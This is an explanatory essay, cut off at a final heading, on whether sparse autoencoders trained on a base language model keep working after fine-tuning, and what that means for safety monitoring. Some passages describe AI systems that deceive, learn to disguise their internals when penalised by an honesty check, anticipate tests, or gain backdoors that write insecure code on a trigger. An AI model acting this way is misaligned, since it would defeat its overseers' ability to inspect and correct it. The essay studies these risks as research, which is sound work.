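# Do sparse autoencoders trained on a base language model still work after fine-tuning, and what would that mean for AI safety?

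## Sparse autoencoders, base models and fine-tuning

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into interpretable parts called features. Ideally, each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as text in Arabic script or a mention of the Golden Gate Bridge.

An SAE is trained on one model, but developers keep modifying their models. They start with a base model, which has learned only to predict general text, and fine-tune it, meaning they train it further, into a chat assistant, a coding model or a mathematics model. Fine-tuning changes the numbers that the SAE takes as input, and may change them enough to make the SAE useless. This matters for AI safety because fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safety training, which is when people would most want to inspect the model's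 internals.

### Activations, neurons and superposition

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer it computes a vector of numbers for each token, called an activation. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer takes its input from the residual stream and adds its output back to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, define the residual stream as the sum of the token's embedding (the vector the model starts from) and the outputs of all the layers so far. Most SAEs take the residual stream as input, so changing the weights of an early layer can alter the input of every SAE at later layers.

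The individual numbers in an activation mostly can't be interpreted on their own. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons, the individual units of a layer. One neuron responded to a mixture of academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. There is even less reason to expect single numbers in the residual stream to be meaningful, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the weights to match, and get a model that behaves identically.

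The usual explanation is superposition. A network can store more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature a direction rather than a neuron, and letting the directions overlap a little. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) demonstrated this in tiny networks with five features to store in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored the two most important at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. The drawback is interference, since one active feature looks like slight activity in the features whose directions overlap with it. Rare features seldom occur together, so the tradeoff is often worthwhile. The number of nearly perpendicular directions also grows exponentially with the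 dimension, so a real model with thousands of dimensions has room for a great many features. According to the paper, it was very unclear how far the toy results carry over to real models.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

If an activation is a sum of a few directions out of a large stock, then interpreting it means finding the stock and working out which directions are in use. An SAE does this in two steps. An encoder turns the activation x into a much longer list of feature strengths, f(x), and a decoder rebuilds an approximation of the activation, x̂, from that list:

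f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the bias vectors b. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one feature, and the columns together form the dictionary. The function σ sets most of the list to zero. The training loss trades two things against each other:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ · (a penalty that grows with the activity in f(x))

The squared term is the reconstruction error, and λ sets how much error is acceptable in exchange for fewer active features. Without the sparsity penalty, a dictionary with more directions than dimensions could reconstruct every activation perfectly and still be uninterpretable.

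SAE designs differ mainly in how they enforce sparsity. Early SAEs use ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and an L1 penalty on the sum of the feature strengths. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) adopted TopK, which keeps the k largest entries, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which set every entry below a learned threshold to zero and use a penalty that counts the active features. The choice matters for fine-tuned models because a TopK SAE activates about k features on any input, whereas with ReLU or JumpReLU the number can rise or fall when the activations change.

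Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million features on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a token, and the reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variance in the activations. About two thirds of the features in the largest SAE were dead, meaning they never activated in a sample of ten million tokens.

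### A worked example

*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates superposition by storing three colours in two dimensions. The example is small enough to run through an SAE by hand. Red is the direction (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2). These three arrows have length 1 and are 120 degrees apart. An SAE for this example can use the arrows as the columns of W_dec, with zero biases, ReLU for σ, and an encoder that takes the dot product of the activation with each arrow.

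If only red is active, at strength 1, then x = (1, 0). The dot products with red, green and blue are 1, −1/2 and −1/2. ReLU removes the negative ones, which were pure interference, and leaves f = (1, 0, 0). The decoder returns (1, 0), which equals x exactly.

If red and green are both active at strength 1, their sum is x = (1/2, √3/2), and the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1. After ReLU, f = (1/2, 1/2, 0). The SAE identifies the right two colours but at half their strength, so the reconstruction is half the correct length, with a squared error of 1/4. Doubling the encoder's weights would fix this case but break the previous one, where red would come out at strength 2. With this dictionary, no one-layer ReLU encoder gets every single colour and every pair exactly right. Training finds a compromise, which is better the more rarely features coincide. If all three colours are active at equal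 strength, the arrows cancel to (0, 0), the same activation as when no colour is active, so no encoder could tell the two cases apart.

The overlap in this example is large because there are only two dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues quote a classical lower bound on the largest overlap (the absolute dot product) among n unit directions in d dimensions, √((n − d) / (d(n − 1))). For three directions in two dimensions, the bound is 1/2, which is exactly the overlap between the colours. For 65,536 directions in 4,096 dimensions, a realistic size for an SAE, it is about 0.015.

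The L1 penalty also shrinks feature strengths, as the pure red case shows. If the SAE assigns red a strength of f, the loss is (1 − f)² + λf, which is smallest at f = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.2, that gives 0.9 when the true strength is 1. Gao and colleagues list this shrinkage among their reasons for preferring TopK. A penalty that counts active features is the same at any nonzero strength, so it leaves f at 1.

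### Labels, ablation and steering

Training an SAE produces directions and strengths but no labels. Since a dictionary can hold millions of features, language models now write most of the labels. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that runs the SAE over ten million tokens of text. For each feature, a language model reads 40 short passages that activated the feature and proposes a description to serve as its label. Another model uses the description to try to tell passages that activate the feature from passages that do not, and its success rate is the label's score. Writing the descriptions costs about $200 per million features.

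Scores for feature labels can depend more on the evaluation setup than on the SAE. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) varied the text corpus, the random draw of passages, the describing model and the wording of the description, and compared the effects with those of changing the SAE's design. For one common score on the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance and the SAE's design for less than 7%. Average scores were fairly stable, but the ten best-scoring features on one draw often overlapped with the ten best on another no more than expected by chance. So a drop in label scores between a base model and its fine-tuned variant means little unless both were scored with the same pipeline, preferably over several draws.

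A label of this kind describes the texts on which a feature is active, but does not show that the feature influences what the model does. To test that, researchers change the feature's strength while the model runs. They can ablate the feature by setting its strength to zero, or steer with it by pushing its strength up or down. Steering either clamps the strength to a chosen value or adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activation h, which becomes h + c·d, where d is the direction scaled to length 1 and c sets how much of it is added.

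Bricken and colleagues tested a feature they had labelled "Arabic script". Arabic script made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the feature was active. Changing the feature's activation also had the effects the label predicts. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting Arabic characters. When they pinned it to its highest observed value, the model continued a prompt that counted from 1 to 10 with Arabic script.

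Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on a base model may not still work after fine-tuning. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) steered a feature in the chat model Qwen3-1.7B that responded most strongly to disclaimers about being an AI. Without steering, the model gave such disclaimers in 87.5% of its answers to questions about its identity. Strongly increasing the feature reduced this to zero. A moderate increase made the model answer in the voice of a contemplative philosopher, though only a minority of those answers were fully coherent. Decreasing a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B-it replaced the disclaimer with a collective "we", and the text stayed coherent. Both SAEs were trained on base models but applied to chat models, so imperfect transfer may partly explain these results. Whatever the cause, a feature can keep its label on a fine-tuned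 model without keeping its effect, so the two need separate tests.

### Kinds of fine-tuning

"Fine-tuned" covers procedures that change a model in quite different ways. Instruction tuning trains the base model on requests paired with good responses. It is the standard first step towards a chat assistant, and "it" or "instruct" in a model's name usually refers to it. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answers, a reward scores them (based on human preferences, say, or a program that checks mathematics), and training makes the high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Distillation from a reasoning model trains another model, usually a smaller one, on the stronger model's long worked solutions. The smaller model learns to reason at length by imitation, without necessarily going through reinforcement learning itself.

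Narrow domain tuning uses data from a single field. Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea (2024), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, tested two such models, a version of Google's Gemma-2b trained on Python code and a version of Mistral-7B trained on mathematics problems. The Python model started from the instruction-tuned Gemma, so it was two rounds of training away from the base model its SAE was trained on, while the mathematics model was only one round away. A difference between their results could therefore come from the extra round as much as from the subject matter.

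Any of these procedures can update the weights in full or by a low-rank method, such as the widely known LoRA (low-rank adaptation). Full fine-tuning can change every weight. A low-rank update leaves the original weight matrix W fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices, giving W + BA. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, which has about 16.8 million entries, a rank-16 update trains only 131,072 numbers, under 1% as many. This limits how the matrix can change, but the activations may still change a lot. Which layers are updated also matters. Kutsyk and colleagues note that an SAE transfers trivially if fine-tuning did not change the activations at its layer, as when only later layers were trained. Both of their variants were fully fine-tuned.

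In the colour example, suppose fine-tuning turns the red direction by 30 degrees towards green, so that pure red now produces the activation (0.87, 0.5). The old encoder outputs only red, at 0.87. The decoder then returns (0.87, 0), losing a quarter of the activation's squared length. Someone who looked only at the list of active features would see a slightly weak red and no sign of the error. Fine-tuning could also leave all three directions unchanged but make red and green occur together more often. The dictionary would then still be correct, but the encoder would get more of the feature strengths wrong.

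### Why not train a new SAE each time?

The main obstacle is the computing power and storage that SAEs require. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) describes a public suite of more than 400 SAEs covering the layers of Google's Gemma 2 models, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens. The suite took over 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and about 20 pebibytes of disk space for stored activations. Nearly all of its SAEs are for base models, and those for instruction-tuned models cover only one model size at three layers. Its successor, *Gemma Scope 2* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2025), includes an instruction-tuned counterpart for every SAE, but Google made these by training the base SAEs a little further. McDougall and colleagues still call such suites expensive compared with simpler tools such as linear probes, classifiers that read a single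 property from the activations.

Fine-tuned variants, by contrast, are cheap, and anyone with access to the weights can make one. A single user made the Python version of Gemma-2b. Kutsyk and colleagues observe that only a few organisations can afford to pretrain a competitive base model, so the number of base models that need an SAE is manageable. They contrast this with the million models that Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, already hosted in 2024. Nobody is going to train a full suite of SAEs for each of those, so for most variants the only SAE available will be the one trained on the base model.

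## The safety argument and what transfer would have to mean

If base SAEs keep working on fine-tuned variants, researchers save a lot of computing power. Kutsyk, Mencattini and Florea also hoped for a safety benefit. They cite earlier findings that a small amount of fine-tuning can erase a model's alignment, and they ask whether interpretability is equally fragile. If it is sturdier, they suggest, AI safety might come through "digital neuroscience" rather than simply through more fine-tuning.

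The suggestion takes up only a few sentences of their post, which was a course project about measuring SAEs. Spelled out, it goes roughly like this:

1. There are few base models to interpret but a great many fine-tuned variants.
2. A little fine-tuning can remove a model's behavioural alignment, meaning safe conduct that developers produced by training on its outputs, such as refusing harmful requests.
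3. Interpretability tools built on a base model keep working on its variants.
4. So interpretability survives fine-tuning better than behavioural alignment does.
5. So reading models' internals may be a sturdier route to safety than further fine-tuning.

The first three are empirical premises. The first is hard to dispute, and a good deal of evidence supports the second. SAE transfer experiments test the third, which some safety research already relies on. For *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers trained an SAE with 2.1 million features on the base model of GPT-4o, then applied it to chat conversations in post-trained versions of the model. Their conclusions about those versions depend on the SAE still working there.

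The fourth step is also empirical, and it doesn't follow from the second and third unless all three concern the same fine-tuning. Light fine-tuning might remove refusals while barely changing the activations, and heavier fine-tuning might remove refusals and also make the SAE stop working. The experiments in the post can't settle this. Of the two variants, only the Python model started from an instruction-tuned model and so could have had any safety training to lose, and the SAE failed on that model. Kutsyk and colleagues didn't measure refusals in either variant.

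The fifth step depends on unstated assumptions. One is that someone has already interpreted the base model well enough to have something worth carrying over, since an SAE by itself only supplies a list of features. Another is that the base SAE's dictionary includes the features that matter for safety. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) separates features that only look exclusive to a chat model from those that are truly absent from the base model, and an SAE trained only on the base model has had no chance to learn the absent ones.

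Finally, an SAE can prevent harm only if someone runs it and acts on the result, whereas a model's refusals can work without anyone watching. A person who fine-tunes an open model to remove its refusals has no reason to monitor it. The argument therefore seems strongest for a developer or hosting company that controls the model and worries about accidental damage, and weakest for deliberate misuse of open weights.

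### Digital neuroscience

The phrase comes from Holden Karnofsky, who writes about AI risk on the blog Cold Takes. He used it in August 2022 in *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?*, and in December he listed the idea as one of his three main hopes in *High-level hopes for AI alignment*.

Karnofsky argues that behaviour is weak evidence about a very capable system, because a system that isn't deceptive looks much like one that deceives well. He compares this to the cyclist Lance Armstrong, who seemed unusually clean during a crackdown on doping but turned out to have been very good at hiding his own. Digital neuroscience would avoid this problem by examining the system's internals to learn what it is aiming for.

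Karnofsky describes several degrees of success in decoding AI systems. In the worst case, they stay about as hard to decode as human brains. "Basic mind-reading" would detect whether a system's internal beliefs contradict its statements, or whether it is pursuing some strange goal. "Advanced mind-reading" would explain its reasoning in detail, including how any unintended goal arose, and "mind-writing" would change the internals directly. He gave basic mind-reading about a 50/50 chance if transformative AI was less than a decade away, and expected it to succeed given several decades.

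Even if a base SAE transferred perfectly, an active feature would not be enough to show what the model is doing. A feature labelled "deception" may be active because the model is deceiving someone or because it is summarising a spy novel. Kutsyk and colleagues quote Anthropic researchers' point that any model that represents the world has to represent bad behaviour, so finding such a feature proves little. We would also need to know how the model uses it.

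Karnofsky's August essay also separates testing from training. It imagines an AI company, Magma, that can check a system's internal state for honesty. If Magma rewards honest-looking internals and penalises dishonest-looking ones, it may train systems to disguise their internals. If it uses the check only for testing, a system that has never faced such a penalty will probably reveal its problems, unless it is capable enough to anticipate the test. When the check finds dishonesty, Karnofsky thinks Magma should usually conclude that its methods are failing and look for better ones, rather than just penalise the dishonesty and move on.

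This limits how far digital neuroscience could replace fine-tuning. Developers who use it in the way Karnofsky considers safest can learn that their training went wrong. They would then need another method to fix the model, and the obvious candidate is better training.

### Two meanings of outer alignment

Kutsyk and colleagues say studies like theirs matter because of "the weakness of outer alignment forced by some ad-hoc finetuning". They seem to use "outer alignment" to mean good conduct that fine-tuning imposes on a model from outside. The term usually means something else in the alignment literature, and this affects what their argument can show.

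The standard definition of inner alignment comes from Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. Training selects among possible models by some criterion, such as a loss function or a reward, which they call the base objective. The "base" here is unrelated to base models. The trained model may pursue an objective of its own, which they call the mesa-objective. Outer alignment is the problem of making the base objective match the programmers' intended goal, and inner alignment is the problem of making the mesa-objective match the base objective.

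Their example is an agent that learns to navigate mazes in which all the doors are red. The programmers want it to reach doors and reward it for reaching doors, so outer alignment is fine. The agent may still learn to seek red things, which would be a failure of inner alignment, and in a maze with blue doors and other red objects it would go to the wrong place. If the programmers want doors but mistakenly reward the agent for reaching anything red, an agent that learns to seek red things has learned what the reward specified. This is a failure of outer alignment because the reward itself is wrong.

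On this definition, outer alignment is a property of a training objective, so later fine-tuning can't erase it. If a user fine-tunes a chat model on Python code and it stops refusing harmful requests, the developer's original objective is still as good or bad as it was. The user has trained the model on a different objective, predicting Python code, which gives no weight to refusals. The model has lost behavioural alignment, and the second premise is right if it is restated as a claim about that.

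The conclusion changes more. Digital neuroscience can't replace outer alignment, because whoever builds the system still has to choose what to train it for. Reading the model might reveal that they chose badly. If a tool showed that the maze agent was tracking redness, the programmers would know there was a problem before the agent met a blue door. They would then have to check the reward to find out what was wrong, since the agent's internals could be identical whether they had rewarded doors or red things.

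### Six things "transfer" could mean

The third premise has a vagueness of its own, since a tool can "keep working" in more than one sense. Transfer here means applying a base SAE to a variant unchanged. (Some researchers use the word differently: Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, convert an SAE's weights for use in a model of another size, by means of a learned mapping between the two models' residual streams.) Even in the narrow sense, someone who says that an SAE transfers could be making any of at least six claims, which form a ladder from weak to strong:

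1. The SAE reconstructs the variant's activations.
2. The same features fire on the same inputs.
3. The features mean the same.
4. The features have the same causal effects.
5. Circuits built from the features still hold.
6. A safety verdict on the base model carries over to the variant.

### From reconstruction to meaning

The claim about reconstruction is the easiest to test. Researchers measure explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE captures, and L0, the average number of features active on a token. They also run the model up to the SAE's layer, replace the activation with its reconstruction, let the model finish, and record how much worse it predicts the next token. The claim holds if all these numbers are close to those of an SAE trained on the variant itself. It fails if the error grows a lot, or if the SAE needs many more active features to keep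 the error down. Explained variance is negative when the reconstruction is a worse guess than the average activation, as it was for the Python model.

These numbers are averages, so they can hide small but important errors. An SAE can completely lose a direction that accounts for 0.1% of the variance and still explain the other 99.9%. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives a milder example. It compared base SAEs for Gemma with copies trained further on chat data. The two had similar prediction losses but differed in how well they reconstructed the refusal direction, a direction in the activations that controls whether the model refuses. The cosine similarity between the true direction and its reconstruction was 0.98 for the further-trained SAEs and 0.86 for the base SAEs. Squaring these figures shows that about 26% of the squared length of the base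 SAEs' reconstruction pointed away from the true direction, compared with 4% for the further-trained SAEs. The paper calls this advantage slight, but it might not be slight for someone monitoring refusals, and it was not visible in the average losses.

An SAE can also reconstruct the variant well while using different features than it uses for the base model. To check this, researchers run the same text through both models and compare the features token by token. Kutsyk and colleagues correlated each feature's strength in one model with its strength in the other. In *Feature Drift* (2026), Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues divided the number of features active in both models by the number active in either. Their SAEs keep 100 features per token, so a score of 0.5 means the models share about 67 of them, and 0.1 means about 18. On tokens where the base and chat models' activations had diverged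 most, scores ranged from 0.1 to 0.5, although the base SAEs reconstructed the chat models fairly well overall.

A low score may mean that the SAE is picking out the wrong features in the variant, or that the variant is using different ones. Galichin and colleagues favour the second explanation, which they call feature drift, because reconstruction was good. But the diverging tokens were only about 13% to 17% of the total, so reconstruction could be good on average and still be poor on those tokens.

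A safety tool should detect real feature drift. If fine-tuning taught a model to deceive its users, the SAE's output should change. Differences in feature firing are therefore evidence against transfer only when they don't match a real change in the model, which is hard to establish without training a second SAE on the fine-tuned model.

Even if the same features fire on the same text in both models, their labels could be wrong for the text the fine-tuned variant handles in practice, because most labels for a base SAE come from ordinary pretraining text. Heindrich, Torr and colleagues (2025) point out in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* that an abstract feature can show up differently in different domains. They used a range of datasets to study whether a model recognises that a question is answerable.

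If a feature's label transfers, a description written from passages that activate the feature in the base model should predict equally well which passages activate it in the fine-tuned model, on both chats and web pages. The label has not transferred if the description's score drops by more than it normally varies between samples of passages, or if a new description written from passages that activate the feature in the fine-tuned model is about something else.

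A label can also fit every passage that activates a feature while the feature misses other passages it should activate on. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, describe one form of this, called absorption. India implies Asia, so an SAE with a feature for India can use fewer active features by leaving its Asia feature off whenever India comes up. The benchmark they use, SAEBench, measures absorption by training a linear probe for a concept, then looking for tokens where the probe is right, the concept's main features are inactive, and some other feature pointing the same way is active. If a base SAE's "deception" feature missed one rare kind of deception, it would look fine on ordinary text but much worse on a variant of the model that specialised in that kind.

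### From causal effects to a safety verdict

A feature can keep its label after fine-tuning but have a different effect on the model, so researchers also ablate the feature or steer with it, by the same amount in the base and fine-tuned models, and compare the results. The effect transfers if the resulting change is of the same kind and roughly the same size in both models, and a random direction of equal length doesn't produce it. It doesn't transfer if the feature still fires on its usual text but changing it has no effect or a new one.

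Gupte and colleagues describe two tests from SAEBench that give partial evidence about the effects of features. RAVEL changes the features for one attribute and separately scores whether that attribute changes in the model's output and whether the other attributes stay the same. Targeted probe perturbation sets the features for one class of text to zero and checks whether only the probe for that class loses accuracy. The second test is weaker evidence about effects because it shows that the SAE stores different concepts in different features, and a model can store information that it doesn't use.

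Some measurements that seem to test a feature's effects would show agreement almost regardless of how fine-tuning changed the model's use of that feature. Kutsyk and colleagues computed how much each feature directly raises or lowers the score of every possible next token in the base model and in the variant. The results agreed closely even for the Python model. At first they took this to mean that the features had similar downstream effects, but they soon added a correction. The calculation multiplies the same SAE direction by each model's final weight matrix, so close agreement mainly shows that fine-tuning barely changed that matrix. They hadn't checked whether the variant still used the same direction for the feature.

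Even if each feature keeps its own effect, fine-tuning may change the connections between features. A circuit is a set of features and the connections between them that together carry out a computation. In a hypothetical circuit, a feature for harmful requests activates a feature for refusing. Fine-tuning might remove that connection but leave both features intact. The first feature would still respond to harmful requests, and steering with the second could still make the model refuse, but the first would no longer activate the second.

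To test a circuit on a variant, researchers could ablate everything outside it and see whether the behaviour persists, then cut individual links and see whether the behaviour changes as it did in the base model. The circuit has failed to transfer if the behaviour survives without it, or if the circuit no longer produces the behaviour. This is much more work than testing single features, and it often requires SAEs at many places in the model, each of which adds some reconstruction error. Kutsyk and colleagues left circuit testing out of scope, partly because there was no standard way to analyse circuits made of SAE features in 2024.

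A safety verdict is partly a claim about what a model lacks. Kutsyk and colleagues take from Anthropic's researchers the hope of listing all of a model's features and then proving, for example, that no deception feature takes part in certain circuits. But every circuit in the base model could survive fine-tuning while the fine-tuned model gained a new one, such as a backdoor that makes it write insecure code whenever a trigger phrase appears. Showing that the old circuits survived would therefore not be enough to extend the verdict to the fine-tuned model. That would also require evidence that fine-tuning added nothing relevant, a claim that a single counterexample would refute.

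It isn't obvious that anyone should want a base model's safety verdict to carry over automatically to a fine-tuned variant, because the argument starts from cases in which fine-tuning makes a model less safe, and in those cases the verdict would be wrong. The most ambitious kind of transfer that Kutsyk and colleagues describe is more sensible. It would let researchers repeat the base model's circuit analysis on the variant with the same SAE, and so prove or disprove that the variant is safe. They admit that "proving safety" is a highly vague idea. This kind of transfer also requires a verdict on the base model first.

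How much transfer the safety argument requires depends on how people want to use the SAE. For detecting a possible problem, it may be enough that the relevant features keep their meaning. If a feature for concealing information activates while a fine-tuned model reports on its own work, that is a reason to investigate, even if other features have changed. Correcting the model by steering also requires the features to keep their effects on its behaviour. Reassurance that a model is safe requires much more, because the known features being inactive is weak evidence if fine-tuning could have added others. Anyone who hopes to rely on digital neuroscience instead of behavioural alignment needs this reassurance, because they have to decide which models are safe to use.

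### What a sound test has to compare

Even the weakest of these claims is hard to test, because several things tend to change at once. In *Llama Scope*, which presents 256 SAEs for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, He, Shu and colleagues (2024) list three: the language model, the data used to train the SAE, and the downstream task. They point out that Templeton and colleagues, who found that SAEs trained on ordinary text also worked on chats, used an instruction-tuned model throughout. That result therefore covers new text but not moving an SAE to a new model.

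The minimum is a comparison of two models on two kinds of text, with the same base SAE each time:

| | Pretraining text | Chats, or whatever the variant is for |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | The baseline | Effect of the text alone |
| Fine-tuned variant | Effect of fine-tuning alone | Both effects together |

Published tests usually leave some of this out. Kutsyk et al. ran the base and fine-tuned models only on the SAE's original training text, which isolates the effect of fine-tuning, but they acknowledge that people mostly use a mathematics model for mathematics. He et al. compared the base and instruction-tuned models on chats. Splicing in one of their SAEs raised the prediction loss by 0.162 in the base model and 0.090 in the instruction-tuned one. They warn that this doesn't necessarily mean the SAE works better on the instruction-tuned model, which it was not trained on, because predictions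 on chats may be less sensitive to errors in the activations.

Galichin and colleagues tested three of the four combinations of model and text, leaving out the variant on pretraining text. They found that switching to chats hurt reconstruction more than switching models did, so anyone comparing only the baseline with the variant on chats would have blamed fine-tuning for a loss that came mostly from the text. Because they didn't test the fourth combination, they can't say whether fine-tuning hurts reconstruction as much on pretraining text as it does on chats.

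Formatting is also part of the choice of text. Chat models are trained with special markers around each turn of a conversation, which base models mostly haven't learned to use. When Galichin and colleagues looked for features that respond to harmful requests, they read the chat model's activations at the last token of the chat template and the base model's at a line break after the request. Only 5 of the top 64 features were the same in both models. Some of that difference may come from reading activations at different kinds of token rather than from fine-tuning. For safety, the text should include the situations people want to monitor. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* used ordinary text without chat formatting, harmful prompts with it, and the model's own answers to instructions.

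The other comparison is with a native SAE, one trained from scratch on the variant. Without it, we can't tell whether a mediocre score means that the base SAE transferred poorly or that the variant's activations are hard for any SAE to reconstruct. The two SAEs should have the same size, sparsity, training text and amount of training, or those differences will also affect the gap between their scores. Galichin and colleagues trained their base SAEs on 2 billion tokens of ordinary text and their native SAEs on 0.5 billion tokens of chats. The native SAEs had less training but more suitable text, so the change of model can't explain all of their advantage on chats. A third SAE, trained on the base model's activations on chats, would help separate the effect of the training text from that of the change of model.

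*DLM-Scope* (2026) comes closer to a fair comparison, using Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked tokens instead of writing from left to right. The base and native SAEs had identical training settings, and the researchers spliced both into the same instruction-tuned model at several layers and levels of sparsity. The two performed almost identically except at the deepest layer, a difference that testing only a single middle layer would have missed.

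Gupte and colleagues used a similar design for pruning, which removes some of a model's weights so that it takes less compute to run. They removed half the weights in the main matrices of GPT-2 and Gemma-2-2B, then tested the original SAE on the pruned model against one retrained on that model with the same dataset. They also tested an option that takes little compute, the original SAE with some of its own weights removed. This comparison is useful because the practical choice is rarely just between reusing an SAE and training a new one.

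A native SAE can also help show whether fine-tuning removed a concept or only changed the direction that represents it, which the base SAE can't show alone. In the comments on the 2024 post, a reader suggested looking for features that go dead after fine-tuning, as a sign of what the variant can no longer recognise. The reply was that the variant might still represent the concept in a different direction. If a second SAE, trained on the variant, has a feature whose activity across the same text is similar to the dead feature's activity in the base model, the concept has moved.

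Failing to find a match is weaker evidence, because the variant's SAE may have missed some of the features the variant uses. Even two SAEs trained on the same model learn somewhat different dictionaries if they start from different random points. A careful test would therefore include a second SAE trained on the base model, to measure how many features have no match even without fine-tuning.

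## Estimating in advance how far fine-tuning has moved the model

Testing a base SAE properly on a fine-tuned variant takes some work, and there are far too many variants to test them all. It is easier to compare the weights of the two models, or to run both on the same text and compare their activations at the SAE's layer. Neither check uses the SAE. Kutsyk and colleagues suggest comparing activations to pick promising variants from the many on Hugging Face, but they call the link between similar activations and SAE transfer an "unproven heuristic".

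### Comparing the weights

Comparing the weights of the base and fine-tuned models requires no text. The comparison is conclusive if no weight up to the SAE's layer has changed, because the SAE then works exactly as before.

Any other result is only suggestive. The best-known warning sign comes from Gemma v1 2B. Kutsyk and colleagues cite earlier work that found an unusually large gap between the weights of its base and chat versions, and used this gap to explain why the base SAE couldn't reconstruct the chat version's activations. Their Python variant started from that chat version, so its weights were already far from the base model's before any training on Python.

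The size of a weight change is an unreliable guide to its effect, because a change ΔW affects an activation x only through the product ΔW·x. A large change may do little if it acts on directions that rarely occur in the model's activations, and a small one may do a lot. Some summary measures can also miss large changes. Kutsyk and colleagues reported that the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of squared entries) of the Python variant's final weight matrix was 1.117 times the base model's. A ratio near 1 shows that the matrix has kept its overall size, but rotating a matrix can change nearly every entry while leaving the ratio at exactly 1.

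Counting how many weights changed can mislead as well. Earlier researchers had reported that reinforcement learning changes only a small share of a model's weights. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) traced this in their own experiments to bfloat16, a low-precision number format that rounds away many small updates. When they repeated the training at higher precision, the models performed the same, but the changes were no longer limited to a small share of the weights.

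Shenfeld and colleagues also tested how well several measures of change predict forgetting, the loss of old abilities during fine-tuning. In a small image-classifying network, the size of the weight change accounted for 34% to 58% of the variation in forgetting, depending on how they measured it, and the size of the activation change accounted for 52% to 55%. KL divergence, which measures how far the fine-tuned model's predictions on the new task differ from the original model's, accounted for 96%. In language models, it accounted for 71%. Forgetting is not the same as SAE failure, so these percentages may not carry over, but they are a reason to doubt that the size of a change alone predicts its consequences well.

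### Comparing the activations

Comparing activations shows how the weight changes affected the model on actual text. Kutsyk and colleagues ran each base model and its variant on the SAE's training text and computed the cosine similarity between the two activations for every token. A cosine of 1 means the activations point the same way, and 0 means they are perpendicular. The average was 0.965 for Mistral-7B and its mathematics variant, MetaMath, and 0.669 for Gemma-2b and its Python variant. The base SAE worked tolerably on MetaMath but failed on the Python model.

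The check ranked the two variants correctly, but this is very weak evidence for the heuristic, because there were only two variants and they differed in base model, layer and number of rounds of fine-tuning. The cosines also started near 1 at the first token of each passage and took a few tokens to settle, so a check on very short prompts would make the models look more similar than they are.

A cosine near 1 sounds like almost no change, but the distance can still be large. The squared distance between vectors a and b is

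‖a − b‖² = ‖a‖² + ‖b‖² − 2‖a‖‖b‖ cos θ

If both activations have length r, the squared distance between them is r²(2 − 2 cos θ), so fine-tuning has moved the activation by √(2 − 2 cos θ) times its length. A cosine of 0.96 gives √0.08, a shift of about 28%. At 0.99 the shift is 14%, and at the Python model's 0.669 it is 81%. A shift of only 2% requires a cosine of 0.9998.

The effect of a 28% shift on an SAE depends on the shift's direction. The encoder computes each feature's strength from a dot product, so only the part of the shift along a feature's encoder direction affects that feature. In a model with 1,152-dimensional activations, such as Gemma 3 1B, a random shift would typically have about 3% of its length (1/√1152) along any one direction. That is under 1% of the activation's length, too little to matter for a strong feature. But the SAE may have 262,144 features, and a weak one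 close to its threshold could switch on or off. If the shift is mostly along a few feature directions, those features could change a lot.

A component shared by all tokens also inflates the cosine. Suppose 90% of an activation's squared length is the same for every token. A shift 28% as long as the activation has about 8% of its squared length, which could be almost as large as the 10% that distinguishes one token from another. Real activations can be similarly lopsided. Residual streams contain a few coordinates with very large values, which can dominate a raw cosine, as Tsatsos notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026).

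### Similar activations, different features

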